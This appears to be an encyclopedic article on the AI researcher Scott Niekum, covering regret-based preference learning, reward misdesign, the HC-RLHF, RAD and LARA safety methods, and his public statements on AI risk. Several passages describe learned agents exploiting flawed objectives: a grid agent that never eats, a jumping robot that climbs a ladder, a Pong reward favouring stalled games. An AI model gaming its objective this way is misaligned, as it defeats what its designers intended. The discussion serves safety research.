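UMass Amherst most likely promoted Niekum to full professor in 2026, though sources conflict on his rank. He called himself an associate professor on his home page in November 2025 and a professor in October 2026. The acknowledgements of *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, from June 2026, also list him as "Professor". A month later, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave his rank as associate professor in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, most likely because they reused an older acknowledgement. The college directory, UMass Amherst's *Scott Niekum*, also listed him as an associate professor, but it is weak evidence because it still lists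 him as director of his old Austin lab.

### Preferences based on regret

T-REX and RLHF both use a preference model in which a person compares the total reward in two pieces of behaviour. W. Bradley Knox, Niekum, Serena Booth, Peter Stone and others proposed instead that people judge behaviour by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available choice. They began this work while Niekum was in Austin and published it in January 2024 as "Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions".

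Suppose a delivery car earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for every block it drives. Two video clips start at the same crossing, six blocks from the destination, and each shows three blocks of driving. In clip A the car gets halfway there. In clip B it turns onto a side street and reaches a dead end. The total reward is −3 in both clips, so the usual formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time, although nearly everyone would surely pick A.

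In a world without chance events, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that starts in situation $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that the car could still earn from situation $s$. At the crossing that is 50 − 6 = 44. After clip A the car could still earn 47, and −3 + 47 = 44, so its regret is 0. After clip B it has to drive nine blocks and could earn only 41. Since −3 + 41 = 38, the regret is 6. The new model replaces total reward in the usual formula with regret, with a minus sign, so the probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.998.

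To test this on people, Knox and his co-authors taught participants the rules of a similar delivery game on a grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of short clips. The regret model predicted their choices better than the total-reward model and led to reward functions that produced better policies. The participants knew the scoring and could see the whole map, so they could easily find the best route, whereas someone comparing two long chatbot answers may have little idea what the best answer would be.

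The paper also gives a theoretical argument for regret. Given unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret, the regret model can recover a reward function equivalent to theirs, while the total-reward model sometimes cannot. For example, adding 2 points to every block in the delivery game would not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, but the car would then earn a point for each block and could do best by driving around forever.

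The drawback is that $V^*$ depends on the reward function the software is trying to learn, so the software has to keep re-estimating the best policy as it learns. "Contrastive Preference Learning" (2024), which Niekum wrote with Joey Hejna, Rafael Rafailov and others, avoids this by using regret to learn a policy without a separate reward function.

In "Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward" (2024), Knox, Niekum and others explain why methods based on total reward could work even if people judge by regret. They argue that these methods learn roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. Using this as a reward function is a mistake, but fairly harmless if the designers avoid a particular pitfall, because the learner gets immediate feedback on every action. The wrong preference model may therefore matter less in practice than the dead-end example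 suggests.

### How experts misdesign reward functions

People can also write a reward function directly. In "The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design" (2023), Booth, Knox, Niekum and others studied how experts do this, using the Hungry-Thirsty grid world for which Niekum had evolved reward functions in his first doctoral project. Designers commonly write a reward function, train an agent with it, and adjust the numbers until the agent does well.

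In computer experiments, Booth and her co-authors found that this practice could produce a reward function that worked well for one learning algorithm but badly for another, or for the same algorithm with different settings. They then watched people experienced in reinforcement learning design reward functions, and saw signs that these functions, too, were tailored too closely to one algorithm.

The experts also tended to score each situation by how good it seemed in itself, although an agent maximizes the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, half a point for being hungry but not thirsty, and nothing otherwise. These scores look sensible individually, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects half a point at every step, which can add up to more than it would get by walking back and forth to the food. It would then never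 eat, although the task is to eat. Trial and error may not reveal the mistake, because an algorithm that learns poorly might never discover the higher-scoring behaviour.

### HC-RLHF: a safety test for language models

Niekum's main work on guarantees for language models is HC-RLHF (high-confidence RLHF), which he supervised jointly with Philip Thomas, his co-author on off-policy evaluation. It builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Josef Dai and colleagues. Ordinary RLHF usually trains one reward function for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous. Safe RLHF separates the two goals and trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit, but it does not guarantee that the finished model meets that limit.

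HC-RLHF takes the guarantee from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Andrew Barto and others published in 2019. The designer chooses a limit on harm and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\text{average cost} \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. It may also return no model at all, which counts as safe. A company could then keep using its previous model.

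The first step is to train two scoring models on human comparisons. For each pair of answers to a prompt, people mark which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The reward model learns from the helpfulness labels and the cost model from the harmfulness labels, both with the usual pairwise formula.

Next, the software sets some of the prompts aside and trains the language model on the rest. Training rewards helpful answers and penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. It also applies a deliberately cautious cost limit:

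$$\hat\mu + K\hat s \le \tau$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average cost of the model's answers, $\hat s$ is their standard deviation and $K$ sets a safety margin. When the model breaks this limit, the training increases the penalty on high-cost answers. Chittepu and colleagues make the margin several times larger than an ordinary statistical margin, because a model that trains repeatedly on the same prompts can look safer on them than it is.

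Finally, the trained model answers the prompts set aside earlier. The software computes the average cost $\bar c$ of these $m$ answers and an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

The fraction is the standard error, which measures how far the average could be off by chance, and $t$ depends on the confidence level. The software releases the model only if $U$ is at or below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.10 and the standard error is 0.04. At 95% confidence, $t$ is about 1.65, so $U$ is about −0.03 and the model passes. With a quarter as many test answers, the standard error would be 0.08, $U$ would be about +0.03 and the same model would fail.

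The method can release an unsafe model only if the true average cost is above the limit while its upper bound is below the limit. The true average would then exceed its upper bound, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ if the test average follows a normal distribution. That is a reasonable approximation with many test prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after training them to follow instructions. The comparisons came from BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. When the cost model judged the answers from both methods safe, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF over Safe RLHF 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers, using the Llama models:

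| GPT-4 comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from eight categories of harm | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |

To test the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta = 0.1$. Every model passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. This is only just enough evidence, because if the true failure rate were 10%, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent runs. The runs also didn't show whether the safety test rejects unsafe models, because there were none to reject.

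In another experiment with Llama, the researchers tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The researchers ran each comparison only once and acknowledge that a single trial is not enough to establish Safe RLHF's failure rate.

The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts could become more common after release, or users could rephrase requests to evade detection. They leave handling such changes to later work.

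The guarantee also covers only harm as measured by the learned cost model. If that model assigns a low cost to subtly dangerous medical advice, a language model that gives such advice can pass with 95% confidence. A limit of zero also has no fixed connection to what people consider harmful. The pairwise formula uses only differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave its predictions unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but HC-RLHF leaves them out.

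### Constraining the whole range of costs

An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one model gives 100 answers that each have a cost of −1, while another gives 99 answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 98. Both average −1, so both pass or fail any limit on the average. Niekum had met the same problem in Austin, where he and his co-authors responded by estimating the whole range of a policy's results.

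*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) introduced RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which compares the new model's costs with those of a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. Ideally, the new model's costs would be no higher at any rank. Its median cost would be no higher than the reference model's median, its worst 1% no higher than the reference model's worst 1%, and so on. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

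Few pairs of models are so neatly ordered, so RAD uses a softer requirement:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median. The formula adds up the improvements over the reference model and requires a total of at least $\kappa$. In training, the software samples answers from both models and compares their costs at matching ranks. It uses a smooth approximation so that it can calculate how to change the new model.

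The softer requirement has a serious weakness because it ignores the ranks at which the new model is worse. If every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0, the steady model in the example above scores 1, while the one with the disastrous answer scores 1.98. With $\kappa = 1.5$, only the more dangerous model would pass. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone does not guarantee dominance. They also propose a version that weights some ranks more than others. If all the weight is on the 1% of answers with the highest costs, the steady model still scores 1, but the dangerous one scores 0. A designer could use such weights for a medical system and more even ones for a general assistant.

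In experiments on BeaverTails, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, which is some evidence that it is robust to unfamiliar prompts. HC-RLHF's guarantee does not cover such prompts.

### Safety at the time of answering

HC-RLHF and RAD both retrain the language model, which is expensive and may have to be repeated whenever the safety requirements change. LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), from July 2026, leaves the model as it is and controls which answers it gives. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to a prompt and the software picks the one with the highest score:

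$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$$

where $r$ is helpfulness, $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is a price on harm. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0$ the software picks the first. With $\lambda = 0.6$ the scores are 1.8 and 2.6, so it picks the second.

Designers usually set this penalty weight by hand. Chittepu and colleagues showed how to calculate it from a small set of prompts. In their theoretical version, the average cost never rises as the weight increases, so the software can repeatedly halve the search range to find the lowest weight at which the average cost meets the limit. Any higher weight would sacrifice helpfulness needlessly. For Llama-3.2-3B, the result was 0.6.

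Their theory applies to methods that choose between complete answers. For methods that steer the model word by word, the calculated weight on harmfulness is only a rule of thumb. On 1,024 test prompts, with separate reward and cost models as judges, all the word-by-word methods made the model less helpful. Choosing between complete answers with LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF, which does, performed better.

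When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, a higher penalty for harm still made the word-by-word methods' answers more harmless, but it made almost no difference when the software chose between complete answers. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. This is plausible, but the scoring models they trust more come from the group that created BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's reward and cost models. The outside judge's ratings barely changed for LARA's best-performing version, which is a reason to be careful about how much safer those answers are.

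Unlike HC-RLHF, LARA controls only the average cost and has no final safety test. The price may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used to calculate it, so the researchers suggest recalculating it on random resamples of the prompts and choosing one of the higher values. They have not analysed how well this works.

### The Reinforcement Learning Conference

In February 2023, Niekum spoke about the regret model at an alignment workshop hosted by OpenAI, and in July 2024 he co-organized a workshop on models of human feedback at a major machine learning conference. He also co-founded the Reinforcement Learning Conference, a dedicated meeting for a field that mostly publishes at general machine learning and robotics conferences. UMass Amherst hosted the first one in August 2024, with Niekum as a general organizer. According to his publication list at UMass Amherst, he had four papers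 at the 2025 conference, including the one on HC-RLHF.

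## Public statements on AI risk and on corporate research

### The Google protest

In March 2021, while he was still in Austin, Niekum withdrew from a Google workshop on machine learning and robot safety to protest the company's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The two had led Google's Ethical AI team, and both had left since December.

Explaining himself to James Vincent of The Verge, Niekum said the episode had made him question Google's commitment to ethics and diversity. He also worried that the company had shown "a willingness to suppress science that doesn't align with their business interests". Low (2021) reposted the article in *Google Has Ruined Its Reputation With AI Researchers. Is the Damage Irreparable?*

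The science in question was a paper by Gebru, Mitchell and others on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They warned that these models repeat bias and abusive language from their training data, and that the computing they need harms the environment. Google had a large stake in the technology. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Google researchers had pioneered the Transformer, the neural network design underlying all large language models, in 2017.

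Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said Gebru had offered to resign, which she and Mitchell denied, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Dean also said the paper fell below Google's standard for publication because it ignored too much research on how to reduce the problems it described. Mitchell had searched her email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and Google said it dismissed Mitchell for violating company policies, Inside Higher Ed reported.

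Dean's complaint about quality is hard to reconcile with some of the other evidence in Vincent's article. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who found the finished paper one-sided, still endorsed most of it. Reuters had also reported that Google added a level of review for "sensitive topics" in 2020, and that a senior manager told one author to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google replied that its reviewers included ethicists and human rights specialists and had improved many papers. Even if that is true, it does not rule out the kind of pressure that worried Niekum.

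Hadas Kress-Gazit, a roboticist at Cornell, boycotted the same workshop. She trusted that what Google published was correct, but expected "the truth but not the whole truth". She called the boycott a drop in the ocean next to the number of academics who work with Google. Other researchers protested too, and a leading conference on fairness in algorithms suspended Google as a sponsor, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. Google put Marian Croak, an executive, in charge of its work on responsible AI and changed its review process, but gave no details of the change.

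One professor, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, saw no coherent basis for an academic to take money from the Department of Defense but not from Google. This is awkward for Niekum, since the US military paid for much of his work in Austin. But his complaint was about the suppression of research, and a funder can do terrible things without interfering in the papers it pays for. He also doesn't seem to have objected to corporate money in general, since he shared a $55,000 research award from Amazon in 2019 and later took a part-time post there. He did tell Vincent that Google has "massive influence" on the field through its funding, its media presence and its share of authors and reviewers, and that the same criticism applies to other big technology companies.

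### The statement on extinction risk

Niekum signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. In a single 22-word sentence, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Barto, Philip Thomas, Croak and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

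The Center kept the sentence short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. It contains no probability, date or policy. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as one who put it at 50%, so Niekum's signature shows that he took the risk seriously but not how likely he thought it was.

Two days later, he said more in an interview on NPR's *Morning Edition*, which Michigan Public (2023) published in edited form. He said that people do not know how to tell AI systems accurately what they want. He gave the example of teaching a robot to jump by rewarding it for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot might fetch a ladder and climb it. It would have done what it was asked, but it might have scratched something on the way, and the person teaching it might never have wanted it to touch the ladder. Niekum then asked listeners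 to imagine self-driving cars or AI weapon systems taking people's statements just as literally.

There is good evidence for this part of the argument, some of it from Niekum's own research. Even experienced designers wrote faulty reward functions for the simple Hungry-Thirsty world. Language models can also be trained on a faulty reward, although the ladder example may seem less relevant to them because they would probably understand that "jump" does not mean "climb". Developers train them to maximize a learned score, and that score can be wrong too. In Pong, for example, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games that neither side was winning.

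Getting from a robot on a ladder to the end of humanity is a much longer step, because a machine would need enough power to do damage on that scale and people would have to fail to notice or stop it in time. In support of this step, Niekum said only that as systems become more capable, the types and levels of risk "almost certainly are going to continue to increase", though NPR cut the interview for length and he may have said more. That trend is a reason to worry about worse accidents, but concluding that AI could cause extinction requires a further argument.

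Niekum said AI would have "huge upsides" if people could control it, but that research on safety, regulation and reducing harms had fallen far behind the growth in capabilities. He said the field needed time and resources to catch up.

### Present harms and the "spectrum"

A common objection to such statements is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, had made a version of this argument a few weeks earlier to Struckman and Kupiec (2023) for *Why They're Worried*, their paper for an MIT course. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told them, and "now we must deal with the clear and present danger." Vardi took no position on whether doomsday would come. His worries included economic polarization, more convincing phishing emails and job losses.

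He was talking about the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had signed it, although he disagreed with almost every line. But the objection applies more strongly to the Center for AI Safety's statement, because extinction is the only AI risk it names.

When NPR asked Niekum which harms AI had already caused, he answered that many of them fall more heavily on minorities. Facial recognition works less well on Black people and has led to false arrests, and AI systems have amplified misinformation. "But it's a spectrum," he added, with these harms at one end and the greater ones he expected from more capable systems at the other. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, urging industry and governments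 to confront the threat to human existence while they deal with misinformation and malicious use.

This answers the charge that people who worry about extinction do not care about false arrests. It leaves open whether one concern crowds out the other. That depends on how journalists, politicians and funders divide their attention, and neither Niekum nor Hendrycks offered evidence about it.

Some of the harms also differ in kind, while the word "spectrum" suggests that they differ mainly in size. A facial recognition system that confuses two Black men is bad at part of its job, whereas the robot with the ladder found a clever way around its instructions. A better method for telling machines what people want might not help much with the facial recognition system. There is some overlap, though, because a developer who asks only for high average accuracy can get a system that performs badly for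 a minority, just as a limit on average harm can allow a rare disaster.

Niekum and Vardi may be closer on policy than they appear. Vardi was among the interviewees who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which suggests that he does not consider its dangers minor.

### Barto and the pause letter

Barto signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. It is unclear whether Niekum signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the pause letter as "calling for a specific policy on a clear time frame", whereas the Center intended the extinction statement to establish a consensus about the risks. A person could therefore support one without supporting the other.

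Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories of the letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, including Barto. Hardly any of them expected a pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The sample is small and includes almost nobody who refused to sign, so it is a better guide to the range of reasons for signing than to opinion in the field.

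Barto's explanation of the technical problem closely resembles his former student's. "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for," he said, citing a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that Barto discusses at the end of his reinforcement learning textbook. The system then finds whatever best satisfies its objective, and its designers cannot predict what that will be. In his early years in the laboratory, Barto enjoyed it when a system did something unexpected, but he found this less appealing once the system was a product available to the world.

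Barto called for the caution that is ordinary in engineering. A civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge, he said, would not just build one and let the public try it. He wanted strong regulation of industry that would not inhibit research, but he admitted that this was a quandary. The two goals are hard to reconcile because companies do much of the research on advanced AI themselves. Phillip Isola of MIT said he would be more comfortable if AI development took place only in a research setting, but he conceded that development and research are difficult to separate.

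Six months after the letter, work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), although the debate had deepened public unease. In August 2023, Niekum joined a panel on the Boston radio station WBUR about what AI could mean for art, content and race. Wired quoted him that September in an article on how AI development had accelerated since the letter. In January 2024 he took part in the BBC World Service discussion "Will artificial intelligence erode our rights?", the most recent press appearance listed on his 2024 CV.

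His recorded comments on AI risk come mostly from 2023 and early 2024. The request for time to catch up has since gained support inside the industry. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development.

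### The case for safety at the design stage

In an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, which lists him as an associate professor at UMass Amherst, Niekum doubts that "post-hoc solutions" can deal with every alignment problem, safety concern and harm to society. He believes many of these are best addressed during design, for example with learning methods that take account of risk or models built to make auditing easier. He argues that research on such methods has to begin before the problems appear, because by the time many harms emerge, it will be too late to change the basic technology or the habits that have grown up around it.

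In Barto's analogy, a bridge builder tests a new design before opening it to the public. Niekum argues that some designs may be very hard to test at all, and his work on value alignment verification partly supports this. The proof that a short test is enough holds only under strict assumptions about how the robot represents its goals and what the tester can ask it, so a designer who wants that assurance has to plan for it from the start. Several signatories in *Why They're Worried* made the related complaint that nobody can properly scrutinize the internal reasoning of large language models.

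The history of the Transformer gives some support to the claim about habits. Companies across the industry had adopted the design by the time of the dispute over Gebru's paper, three years after Google's researchers introduced it. Wide adoption makes a technology expensive but not impossible to replace, and critics can still change how companies use it.

Criticism of facial recognition did have an effect, even though it came after the systems were deployed. Joy Buolamwini's 2018 paper *Gender Shades* exposed racial and gender bias in commercial systems that were already in use, so nobody had to build one for her to audit. According to the article that Low reposted, the paper prompted Microsoft to re-examine the accuracy of its technology and IBM to give up facial recognition. But correcting the systems afterwards did little for the people whom the police had wrongly arrested, and Niekum was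 still citing false arrests five years later.

Designers also have to foresee a problem before they can design against it. Isola told Struckman and Kupiec that consequences are very hard to anticipate, and that many people take the pragmatic view that regulation needs a catastrophe first. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, replied in effect that this works only while mistakes are survivable. Developers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI he saw a possible future "where you only have one shot at getting something right". If Rosman is right, the case for early work is strong even if much of that work turns out to address the wrong problem.

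The most obvious evidence against Niekum's claim is RLHF, the subject of much of his own recent research. RLHF and his laboratory's HC-RLHF begin only after a language model's main training, and LARA is applied later still, when the model is already producing answers. His laboratory would have little reason to work on such late corrections if they were useless.

How much this weakens Niekum's claim depends on what "post-hoc" means. If it means "after the main training", his own methods are post-hoc, and their results count against a strong version of the claim. If it means "after the harm has appeared", RLHF before release is part of the design, and there is no conflict. The profile supports the second reading better, because Niekum contrasts early research with reacting "to problems as they arise". He also says only that late fixes will probably not solve everything, and a partial success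 for RLHF does not refute that.

His laboratory's experiments offer a hint that earlier intervention works better. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than LARA. But both methods start with an already trained language model, so the comparison cannot show whether building safety into the main training would have worked even better. A proper test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one with safety measures from the beginning and one with them added at the end, and compare how they behave in situations that neither model's designers had planned for.
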